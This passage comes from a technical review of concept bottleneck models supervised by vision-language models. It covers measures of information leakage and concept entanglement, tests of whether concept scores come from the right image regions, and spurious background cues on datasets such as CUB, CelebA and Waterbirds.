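Concepts with a weak correlation should predict the class poorly. If the model's scores for them predict it well, the scores contain class information from elsewhere. Dividing the average by its largest possible value, Z, gives a result between 0 and 1:

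LEAK = (1 / (k × Z)) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z = 1 − average F1 of the true concepts

The table shows an invented example with three concepts.

| Concepts used | F1 from true values | F1 from predicted scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| weakest | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| two weakest | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| all three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The gaps average 0.2. Since the true concepts have an average F1 of 0.5, Z is also 0.5, and LEAK is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. With all three concepts, the predicted scores are no better than the true values, so comparing only the complete sets would miss the leakage. It shows up in the smaller sets, where the scores of the two weakest concepts predict the class better than their true values do.

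### LEAK results for five models

Debole and colleagues calculated LEAK for the same five models whose class predictions and concept accuracy they had compared.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-supervised CBM | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

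On CelebA, the LLaVA baseline and VLG-CBM leak far more than the other models. One reason may be that LLaVA's prompt included the class name, which could have influenced every concept label. The expert-supervised CBM scores 0.41, so human labels do not prevent leakage. LaBo scores almost the same, but all of its concepts leak a little, whereas most of the expert-supervised CBM's leakage comes from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald".

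The LLaVA baseline's LEAK score of 0.99 on CelebA is probably not exact. If M is the highest F1 that any set of predicted scores reaches, and g is the F1 of the true concepts at some step, the gap at that step is at most M − g, which is never more than M × (1 − g). LEAK therefore cannot exceed M. A score of 0.99 would require the classifiers in the leakage test to outperform the complete LLaVA baseline, which had a task F1 of only 0.95 on CelebA. LaBo's LEAK score of 0.81 on Shapes3d also exceeds its task F1 of 0.76, but LaBo's final layer allows only positive weights, and an unrestricted classifier could well do better. The LLaVA baseline's final layer has no such restriction. Its leakage on CelebA is evidently very high, but the published figure may come from a slightly different calculation.

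LaBo and Label-free CBM, which use CLIP's similarity scores, leak the most on Shapes3d. VLG-CBM's low score of 0.06 is not evidence that it prevents leakage, because its class predictions were close to guesses and there was little class information to leak.

The order changes completely on CUB, where the expert-supervised CBM has the highest LEAK score, at 0.10, and the others score 0.02 or less. These low LEAK scores do not show that the VLM-supervised models have trustworthy concepts. Label-free CBM's concept scores on CUB matched the human labels poorly, yet its task F1 was 0.68, so the concept scores must contain a lot of information about the species. The true concepts contain even more, because each species has its own combination of them. With a large enough set of concepts, the true values therefore predict the species better than any model's concept scores do, which makes the gap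 negative, and LEAK counts negative gaps as zero.

The sorting step is also doubtful on CUB. Correlation with a binary label such as "gender" is meaningful, but the 200 bird species have no natural order. If the calculation used the species' numbers in the dataset, as the published description suggests, renumbering them would change which concepts come first.

### Continuous scores compared with yes-or-no labels

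LEAK compares the model's continuous scores with true values that are only yes or no. This gives the scores an advantage, because a classifier can separate birds into at most two groups with one true concept and eight with three, while continuous scores have no such limit. This may be why the expert-supervised CBM showed large gaps on CUB mainly for small sets of concepts.

Whether the advantage counts as inflation depends on what the extra detail describes. In the "young" example, the difference between 0.73 and 0.70 is unrelated to age, so LEAK should count it. "Bald" is less clear. A model might give 0.05 to a man with very short hair and 0.01 to a woman with long hair. Both scores mean "no", but the difference reflects how much hair is visible, which is close to what "bald" means. The human label omits this detail, and LEAK counts it as leakage because it helps predict gender. "Big lips"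 is also a matter of degree, so part of the expert-supervised CBM's 0.41 may come from coarse labels.

One could test this by rounding the predicted scores to yes or no and recalculating LEAK. Any drop in LEAK would come from fine differences between scores, which could be either legitimate detail or hidden class information. Graded human labels, such as ratings of lip size, would help separate the two. Debole and colleagues report neither comparison, so LEAK is better suited to comparing models with similar scores on one dataset than to estimating the absolute amount of leakage.

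Rounding the concept scores to yes or no would not remove all leakage, because the VLM's errors can also depend on the class. Suppose a dataset has 50 men and 50 women, and 20 of the men and none of the women wear a necktie. If a VLM marks "necktie" on every man and no women, its labels reveal gender perfectly, while the true labels do not.

### Leakage as mutual information

Parisini et al. and Makonnen et al. define leakage without choosing an order for the concepts. Both use the entropy H(y), which measures uncertainty about the class y in bits. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(c, y) is how much knowing the concept c reduces this uncertainty.

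For Parisini and colleagues, concepts-task leakage occurs when a predicted score contains more information about the class than the true concept does. For concept i, with true value c_i and predicted score ĉ_i, the measure is

CTL_i = max(0, (I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)) / H(y))

In the necktie example, the true concept removes 0.24 bits of uncertainty about gender and the VLM's labels remove all 1 bit, so the leakage is 0.76 bits. In the "young" example, suppose half the men and half the women are young, and every face that isn't young gets a score of 0.2. The true concept then gives no information about gender, but the score reveals gender for the young half, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

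Interconcept leakage is extra information about other concepts. It occurs when two predicted scores share more information than the two true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

If black wings and yellow bellies occurred independently but their scores rose and fell together, this measure would be positive. Parisini and colleagues suggest that such overlap can help a model, because the final layer can recover a badly predicted concept from the scores of others. Averaging CTL over all concepts and ICL over all pairs of concepts gives one value of each per model.

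CTL has a blind spot that matters for VLM-supervised CBMs. Suppose "necktie" is the only concept, its score actually tracks beards, and beards reveal exactly as much about gender as neckties do. The subtraction then gives zero, although the score measures the wrong thing. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by asking how much the scores add once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

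Here c and ĉ are the complete lists of true concepts and predicted scores, and the bar means "given". Even when we know who wears a necktie, a score that tracks beards adds information about gender, so the measure is positive.

Researchers can estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the class, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the concept scores. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average negative log probability of the correct class minus the second's.

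This measure has a different limitation on CUB. After the majority vote within each species, the 112 true concepts identify the species exactly, so H(y | c) is zero. Concept scores cannot reduce it further, so the measured leakage is zero for every model, even if its scores poorly match the concepts they are named after.

### What the tests of these measures covered

Parisini and colleagues tested their measures on three kinds of synthetic data, each with weakly and strongly related concepts, and on two photograph datasets, CUB and the skin-lesion dataset HAM10K. They compared the measures with the drop in a model's accuracy when the true concept values replace its concept scores. A large drop means the final layer relied on something other than the concepts.

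A model can predict every concept correctly and still have label information hidden in its concept scores. On one of the synthetic image datasets, two models predicted every concept and class correctly, but one was trained with ten times as much weight on the concept loss. When the true concept values replaced the predicted scores, that model kept its accuracy, while the model with the weaker concept loss lost 67 percentage points. Its final layer had depended on small differences between scores, which the inserted values of 0 and 1 removed. It also had higher CTL and ICL.

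Across all the models, the correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 on HAM10K to 0.84 on one synthetic dataset and was statistically significant in all eight settings. ICL was a weaker predictor and was not significant in three of them. The tests used jointly trained models with reliable concept labels. Parisini and colleagues suggest measuring label-free designs the same way on datasets that have human labels, but did not do so.

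There is less evidence for the measure of Makonnen and colleagues. They generated artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information the scores contained, and the estimates generally fell as the amount decreased. Among the classifiers they tried, XGBoost was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. In a preliminary test, they trained CBMs on artificial data and found less leakage when the concept loss had more weight. They did not test the measure on real images.

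The two groups also disagree about yes-or-no concepts. Parisini and colleagues hold that a "hard" CBM cannot leak, and both of their measures were close to zero for such models. Makonnen and colleagues cite the weaker leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found. They may disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. For Parisini and colleagues, a hard CBM also uses independent training, so its final layer never learns to exploit errors in the predicted concepts. But their formula uses only the true concepts, the predicted concepts and the class, so it gives 0.76 for the yes-or-no necktie labels regardless of how the final layer uses them. The near-zero results therefore probably depend on accurate concept labels, which VLM-supervised CBMs often lack.

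### Conditions that increase leakage

Parisini and colleagues also changed one feature of the models at a time to find out what causes leakage. Leakage increased when they gave the concept loss less weight, although no weight removed it completely. Models leaked more when they passed on unbounded scores than when they passed on probabilities. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when a linear final layer had to predict a class that did not depend linearly on the concepts.

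Most VLM-supervised CBMs meet several of these conditions. They use unbounded scores and a linear final layer, and their vocabularies rarely cover everything that distinguishes the classes. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes that label-free models still classify less accurately than networks without a bottleneck, and concludes that the label-free models' concepts leave out useful information from the image.

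### The case for removing leakage

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts include tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers this. To predict the treatment accurately, the model may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also changes the hidden information, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

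Almudévar and colleagues try to prevent this with the "minimal" CBM that failed to name shapes on Shapes3d. It is trained with a task loss, a concept loss, and a penalty for any difference between a concept's score and a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two young faces should therefore get the same score for "young", whatever their gender. The model also adds random noise to each score during training, which hides small differences that remain.

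To measure the effect, the researchers left some known attributes out of the vocabulary. They estimated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these attributes when the true concepts were already known. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the minimal CBM under the strongest penalty. MPI3D is another dataset with known properties for each image.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed (ordinary / minimal) | Task accuracy (ordinary / minimal) |
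|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 18.1% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 17.6% | 73.8% / 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% / 2.4% | 77.6% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% / 0.7% | 91.1% / 88.7% |

On Shapes3d and MPI3D, where the concepts carry little information about the class, the penalty removes all the extra information and accuracy collapses. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. On CIFAR-10, with a vocabulary of GPT-3 phrases from Label-free CBM, the penalty removes almost none of the extra information. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult when images vary a lot.

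Removing leakage can also make corrections more useful. Correcting many concepts in the ordinary CBMs sometimes increased the number of wrong class predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections, particularly when the researchers corrected only some concepts. The methods hardly differed on AwA2, where there was little leakage to begin with.

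### The case for keeping some of it

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but does not think it should be eliminated. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the concepts cannot be accurate. In the cancer example, it would have to ignore signs that the disease has spread. He wants to keep the extra information but separate it from the concepts, and he calls the result benign leakage.

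It has two conditions. First, each concept's representation must consist of a part for the concept and a remainder, and the remainders together must contain the class information in the image that the concepts miss. Second, the information about each concept that matters for the class must appear only in the concept's own part, so that a correction replaces only this part. In the biopsy example, a doctor could then correct the tumour grade without changing what the model has inferred about the spread of the disease.

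To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong class predictions made with all the predicted concept values replaced by the true ones. The final layer then has to use the concepts correctly and take only the missing information from the remainder. He proves that minimising this loss preserves as much of the missing information as possible, but the proof assumes that the concept information is already separate. He hypothesises that training also produces this separation, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first.

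He tested the idea on CUB using only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model used independent training, which leaves little opportunity for label information to leak into the concept scores. The other, a hybrid trained with the new loss, had 500 additional neurons without concept labels.

| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean concept ROC area | 0.939 | 0.937 |

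The hybrid model was much more accurate, predicted the concepts about equally well and improved when it received corrections. Without the new loss, large hybrid models barely responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds. Without the new loss, only 2.0 were the same.

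These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are complete, because the comparison covers only the five largest weights, and hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed neurons could together determine the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage would explain the class just as incompletely and be less accurate. But a user can see when a model without leakage lacks the concepts needed for a prediction, whereas the hybrid may make a confident prediction based on factors its explanation omits.

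Good results after corrections can also be misleading. In a concept embedding model, each concept has two lists of numbers computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that the list for the correct answer contained more information about the class than the list for the wrong one on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on their other three datasets. A correction can therefore improve the prediction by selecting the more informative list, even if the final layer makes little use of the concept itself.

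Espinosa Zarlenga considers label-free models the strongest case for benign leakage, because their vocabularies are incomplete and their backbone features contain far more information than the concepts. However, Label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM do not meet his conditions. They represent each concept by a single number, so the hidden information and the concept share a score, and correcting that score overwrites both. Hybrid post-hoc CBM has a separate path for extra information, but its training does not ensure that the concept scores stay free of it.

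His additional loss also requires true concept values during training. A designer could use the VLM's labels instead, but the model would then learn to separate the VLM's version of each concept from everything else. If the VLM labeled every man with "necktie", the part reserved for "necktie" would contain gender information, and the loss would not penalize this.

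## Concepts mixed with one another or read from the wrong part of the image

Besides class information, a concept score can carry information about other concepts, so that the score for "black wing" rises whenever the bird's crown is black. It can also depend on pixels outside the part the concept describes. The two problems often occur together, because a "black wing" score computed from the head will reflect the head's features. Researchers test for them separately, using concept labels to measure mixing and the image to check which pixels the score depends on.

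### The DCI disentanglement score

Entanglement is the mixing of several true concepts in one learned concept score. Debole and colleagues measured it with DCI, a disentanglement score that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. It takes four steps:

1. For each true concept, train a non-linear classifier to predict it from all the model's concept scores. A common choice is a random forest, which combines many decision trees.
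2. Record the relevance R_ij, which measures how much the classifier relies on score i to predict true concept j.
3. Divide each score's relevances by their sum, which gives shares P_ij that add up to 1.
4. Calculate how unevenly the shares are spread over the k concepts:

D_i = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_k P_ij

D_i is 1 if score i is relevant to a single concept and 0 if it is equally relevant to all of them. The model's disentanglement is the average of these values, weighted by each score's share of the total relevance. An invented example with two concepts shows the calculation.

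| Concept score | Relevance to true "bald" | Relevance to true "beard" | Shares | D_i | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bald" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| "beard" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 and 0.875 | 0.46 | 0.4 |

The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.30. The "bald" score is lower because a quarter of its relevance concerns beards.

DCI does not measure whether a score matches the concept it is named after. If the "bald" score tracked only beards and the "beard" score tracked only baldness, each would be relevant to a single concept and the model would get a perfect DCI of 1.

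### Oracle impurity and natural correlations

Suppose that bald men in a dataset often have beards. If the "beard" score is imperfect, the "bald" score can help predict beards, even if the model computes "bald" from the scalp alone. DCI counts this as mixing, although the correlation comes from the data.

The oracle impurity score (OIS) compares the model's relevance matrix with a second matrix, R^gt, computed from the true labels instead of the model's scores:

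OIS = (2/k) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |R_ij − R^gt_ij|²

A value of 0 means that the scores are related to the true concepts exactly as the true concepts are related to each other. This requires each entry to measure how well one concept alone predicts another. A classifier given all the true labels at once would copy the "bald" label to predict "bald", and the natural link with beards would not appear in R^gt.

In the next example, each entry is the ROC area for predicting a true concept from one input.

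| Input | Predicting "bald" | Predicting "beard" |
|---|---|---|
| True "bald" label | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "Bald" score of model A | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| "Bald" score of model B | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Model A's score predicts beards as well as baldness itself does, so the second column adds nothing to Model A's impurity. Model B's score predicts beards better than baldness does, which adds 0.20², or 0.04, to the sum.

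But OIS can miss mixing that matches correlations in the data. If nearly all bald men had beards and hardly anyone else did, a beard detector called "bald" would predict both concepts almost as well as the true "bald" label, so OIS would be close to 0. If the "beard" score came from the same detector, both scores would be equally relevant to both concepts, and DCI would also be 0, which for DCI is the bad result. Neither metric is therefore enough on its own, because correlations in the data can lower a model's DCI, and a model that has merely copied them can still get a good OIS.

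### Mixing in five models

Debole and colleagues calculated both measures for the five models in their comparison. High disentanglement and low impurity are better.

| Model | Shapes3d (disentanglement / impurity) | CelebA (disentanglement / impurity) | CUB (disentanglement / impurity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-supervised CBM | 0.99 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.09 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.16 | 0.27 / 0.15 |
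| LaBo | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.10 |

On CUB, VLG-CBM comes close to the expert-supervised CBM, which Debole and colleagues again credit to Grounding DINO's labels. The other three models mix their concepts heavily. A score that is equally relevant to n of k concepts has a disentanglement of 1 − log_k n. With 112 concepts, a disentanglement of 0.75 corresponds to about 3 equally relevant concepts per score, 0.60 to about 7, and 0.18 to nearly 50.

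The models with low disentanglement also have inaccurate concepts. Apart from ties, disentanglement and concept accuracy rank the five models in the same order on all three datasets. This may be partly due to how disentanglement is measured. If no score predicts "black wing" well, the random forest has to combine many weakly predictive scores, which spreads the relevance across them. Low disentanglement can therefore come from weakly predictive scores as well as from scores that mix a few specific concepts.

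The impurity scores differ much less, from 0.08 to 0.20. The expert-supervised CBM on Shapes3d has almost perfect concepts and still has an impurity of 0.08, so this is probably about as low as the test gets in practice. The formula can also exceed the stated maximum of 1 if scores predict several wrong concepts. The published figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than as absolute amounts.

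Debole and colleagues examined the relevance matrix of one run per model to find out which concepts mix on CelebA. The most entangled concepts were "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" in the LLaVA baseline; "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" in LaBo and Label-free CBM; and "gray hair" and "pale skin" in VLG-CBM. Goatees, beards and lipstick all depend strongly on gender, the class in this dataset, so some of this mixing may come from class information that several scores share. That explanation fits "smiling" and "pale skin" less well.

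### What saliency maps showed

The first tests of which part of an image a CBM uses to predict a concept were on CBMs trained with human labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Its main method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image of random noise, changes it step by step into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the concept score along the way. The paper applied this method to jointly and independently trained CBMs on CUB, using training images for which both models predicted the concept correctly.

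For "wing pattern", the saliency maps of both models covered the whole bird. For "leg color", integrated gradients and two other saliency methods failed to highlight the leg. Independent training therefore did not solve the problem, even though it keeps the task loss from affecting the concept scores. The evidence consists of example images, and location accuracy was not scored. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

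*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar saliency maps. A map that looks right for one concept can therefore mislead, because the same pixels may also drive the scores of unrelated concepts. The models could also predict a bird's bill length when the bill wasn't visible.

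### Changing pixels inside and outside the part

Changing the image gives more direct evidence than a map. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024; workshop version 2023) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it. A model respects locality if changes outside this region do not affect the concept score.

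One of their tests searches for the change outside a concept's region that most affects the concept's score. They ran it on synthetic images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of each other, so there was no correlation to exploit, and every model predicted all concepts perfectly. Yet changes elsewhere in the image moved the scores (which range from 0 to 1) by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

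Another test covers either the part a concept describes or an unrelated part and measures how much the concept's score changes. On CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out the pixels around the part's centre. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls.

| Model and dataset | Change with own part covered | Change with unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
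| CBM, synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |

The CBM for synthetic shapes responds mostly to the correct shape here, although the worst-case search could change its scores by the full 1.0. That search shows that pixels outside the shape can affect a score, but not that they normally do.

The changes on CUB look small partly because the average includes absent concepts. Covering a brown wing, for example, should not change a "black wing" score that is already near 0. Comparing the columns is more informative, and on CUB they are almost the same. In one published example, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour.

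Raman and colleagues also proved that a model can predict a concept accurately from other concepts alone. Suppose that s known concept values each predict "black wing" with an error of at most α, and that each occurs in at least a share β of the images. Some predictor that uses only these values then has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

With ten such values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, so the model could be right on about 92% of the images without using the wing. The second term is the chance that none of the ten values occurs, assuming they occur independently. On real birds, many features appear together, so the true error could be higher.

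### The head as a substitute for other parts

A bird's head is often enough to identify its species, so it is a good predictor of every concept with species-level labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the original ones, for which a crowd worker described each photograph. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when the worker was certain. A model with 95% concept accuracy on species-level labels must therefore often predict features that are not visible in the photograph.

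Saralajew and colleagues built a CBM whose features each depend on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so that they could trace where the scores come from. Each concept has its own small layer, and its score is the highest match in any patch. They then measured how often the best-matching patch lay within 15% of the bird's bounding-box diagonal from the part that the concept names.

| Training labels | Head concepts | Body concepts |
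|---|---|---|
| Species-level | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Per photograph | 0.59 | 0.46 |

When trained on species-level labels, the model predicted most body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Labels for individual photographs reduced this, but the model still located some parts poorly, with a success rate of only 0.08 for tails and 0.04 for legs. Restricting a model to small patches makes it possible to see which part produced a score, but the labels determine which part is useful during training.

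The researchers then blurred the part named by each concept. In the patch-based model trained on species-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. In a concept embedding model, blurring the named part lowered concept scores by 0.034, barely more than a random blur did, but changed 19.4% of the model's class predictions. A user who checked the model's concept scores would have had little warning that the blurred part affected its predictions.

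Both models learned from human labels, so poor localization can occur without VLM supervision. The effect of VLM supervision probably depends on how the VLM produces the labels. A VLM that judges each photograph separately could weaken the head shortcut, as individual human labels did. Naming the class in the prompt, or checking only the concepts on the class's list, could bring the shortcut back.

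### Boxes and crops in VLG-CBM

VLG-CBM is the main design that tries to tie concepts to image regions. To do this, Srivastava and colleagues crop training images to a single Grounding DINO box and label only that box's concept as present. If the box contains only the wing, the model cannot use the head to predict "black wing".

On a full image, the box only decides whether the label is 0 or 1. The concept layer receives one list of features for the whole image, and the loss does not penalize using the wrong part. Training the layer to use the right part therefore depends on the crops, which can be rare. In their comparison, Debole and colleagues cropped images with probability 0.1 on CUB and 0.01 on Shapes3d and CelebA.

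The box must also be tight for a crop to help. If the detector draws the box for "black wing" around the whole bird, the crop still includes the head. A crop can also contain other concepts, such as part of a yellow belly next to the wing, but its label marks them as absent, so the concept layer learns from a false negative.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* tested whether VLG-CBM reads its concepts from the right part of the image. The study marked the positions of parts in a sample of images and used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's last feature map. It also set all pixels in a part's box to zero and measured how much of the concept score remained. Separately, GPT-4o judged whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were present in the image.

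| Measure on CUB | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted area contains the part | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| Concept score left after deleting the part | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| Main concepts that GPT-4o confirmed | 44.7% | 68.2% | 76.6% |

VLG-CBM localized concepts less well than Label-free CBM, which uses no boxes, on all four datasets. On photographs of cars, the highlighted area contained the right part for 20.9% of VLG-CBM's concepts, compared with 38.3% for Label-free CBM. Yet GPT-4o confirmed more of VLG-CBM's main concepts than of Label-free CBM's. Labels from boxes can thus make a model better at predicting which concepts are present without making it use the right pixels.

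The locality-aware design divides each image into patches, and CLIP picks the concepts that fit each patch best. The model uses these picks to learn one prototype, or typical feature vector, per concept. An added loss then pulls each concept's heat map towards the patches that resemble its prototype.

The training heat map uses essentially the same formula as Grad-CAM, so the model's high Grad-CAM results partly reflect its training. The improvement is smaller on the deletion test, which is a more independent measure. The model keeps 79.3% of its concept score after the part is removed from the image. Its prototypes also inherit CLIP's biases.

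### Editing the image to find a concept

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) locates concepts with edited images instead of heat maps. Its model converts each medical image into the internal code of StyleGAN, an image-generating network, and predicts the concepts from this code. To locate a concept, the method shifts the code in the direction that raises or lowers the concept's score, generates a new image and subtracts the unedited reconstruction. It repeats this with shifts of different sizes and keeps the pixels that change strongly in at least five of the edits.

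The method needs no boxes for training. On 3,611 images of skin lesions, its average F1 over seven concepts was 63%, the same as a model trained with human location labels. On chest x-rays, it and an ordinary CBM both scored 39%.

The evidence for location is weaker. Fang and colleagues show example images in which their highlighted regions look more precise than those of other methods, but they give no localization score. The skin-lesion dataset includes human location labels, so they could have calculated one.

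The edits show what the generator changes as a concept score changes, which may differ from what determined the score in the original image. Fang and colleagues warn that large edits can also alter correlated features. For example, if lesions with an irregular pigment network are usually also dark, the edit may change both the network and the darkness, and the difference image would highlight both.

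### What maps, boxes and masks leave open

A heat map can show that a concept score depends on the right part of the image, but not that it depends on the right property. If the map for "black wing" highlights the wing, the score may still depend on the wing's shape or the pattern of its feathers instead of its color. Heat maps from deep layers are also coarse, and a position in the feature map does not necessarily correspond to the same position in the image. A map that highlights the wrong part is therefore stronger evidence that the score depends on that part if hiding it also changes the score.

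Boxes have a similar limit. A box shows where a detector matched a phrase, and the match may be wrong, as it must have been for "a loud caw".

Covering or deleting pixels creates images unlike those in training, so a score may change because of the black patch itself. Covering an unrelated part of similar size controls for some of this effect. A more specific test would change only the wing's colour from black to brown. The "black wing" score should then fall while the "black crown" score stays the same. This would test both whether the concepts are mixed and whether they are read from the right place. A person or a separate program has to make the edit, because an edit guided by the model's own concept direction could repeat the model's error.

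### When context is legitimate

Some concepts need context. Judging "large bird" can require something to compare the bird with, and a black wing that looks pale in bright sunlight may be recognisable as black only from the lighting around it. Saralajew and colleagues found that concept accuracy on species-level labels fell from 95.8% with a standard network to 90.4% with patches of 33 pixels and 76.2% with patches of 9 pixels. Part of this loss comes from missing species cues, but very small patches also cut off shapes and patterns. Raman and colleagues accept that a concept's local region can be the whole image.

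They argue that concept predictions based on correlated features no longer separate the concept from the class, and so reject the argument that these features are useful because they make the predictions more accurate. If a model infers a black wing from the species and then lists the black wing as its reason for predicting that species, the explanation is circular.

The opposing argument is that concepts really are related. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list the assumption that concepts are independent as a weakness of CBMs and describe designs that organise concepts in hierarchies. A birdwatcher who has identified a crow can reasonably infer that its hidden legs are black, but would be wrong to claim that the legs are visible in the photograph.

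Whether a model should use context to score a concept depends on what the score is supposed to mean. A model that uses the lighting to judge a wing's colour still relies on the wing. Guessing the wing's colour from the head fails for birds with an unusual combination of head and wing, and a separate concept score would be most useful for those birds.

CUB's original annotations could help separate observation from inference, because the workers also recorded when a feature was not visible. When training on individual photographs, Saralajew and colleagues gave labels marked "not visible" a tenth of the normal weight. A designer could go further and train the model to report "not visible", but the usual species-level labels don't include this information.

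## Spurious cues and reasoning shortcuts

Researchers use the word "shortcut" for two problems in CBMs. One is a spurious cue, an image feature that correlates with a concept or class in the data but does not define it, such as the water behind a gull. The other is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still yields the right class on the training data. A reasoning shortcut can arise even without a spurious correlation in the images, because different sets of concepts can lead to the same classes.

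### Cues with and without a name

The usual test case for spurious cues is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, the background matches the kind of bird 95% of the time, so a classifier could label most of these images correctly from the background alone.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) trained a post-hoc CBM on this dataset with CLIP concepts. The model's five most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". A reader can see from these concepts that the model relies on the background.

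The same cue can also affect the score of a concept whose name describes a relevant feature. Suppose a model's only concept is "hooked beak", and the concept's score is 0.6 for a hooked beak plus 0.8 for visible water. The final layer predicts "waterbird" if the score is above 0.7.

| Photograph | "Hooked beak" score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 1.4 | waterbird |
| waterbird on land | 0.6 | landbird (wrong) |
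| landbird on water | 0.8 | waterbird (wrong) |
| landbird on land | 0.0 | landbird |

This model classifies 95% of the training images correctly, and water never appears in its explanations. If it predicted "waterbird" for a sparrow in front of a lake, the explanation would be a hooked beak. A user could correct the hooked-beak score for that image, but the next sparrow near water would get the same wrong score.

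Enouen and Galhotra argue that CBMs without human concept labels make shortcuts more explicit, so users can find and remove them. This depends on the vocabulary containing a word for the cue, and they deliberately added background words to theirs. If a designer left these words out, the explanations would mention only birds, but water in the image could still raise the scores.

### How a VLM's biases reach the concept scores

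CLIP compares a phrase with the whole picture, so things that usually accompany a concept can raise its score. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together across pictures of cats, dogs and cars. As a result, "tail" scores high even on photographs that show only a cat's face.

These associations probably come from CLIP's training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) finds that CLIP performs better on combinations of concepts that often occur together in that data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 versions of CLIP, describes links between objects and backgrounds, such as zebras and grassland, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in VLMs.

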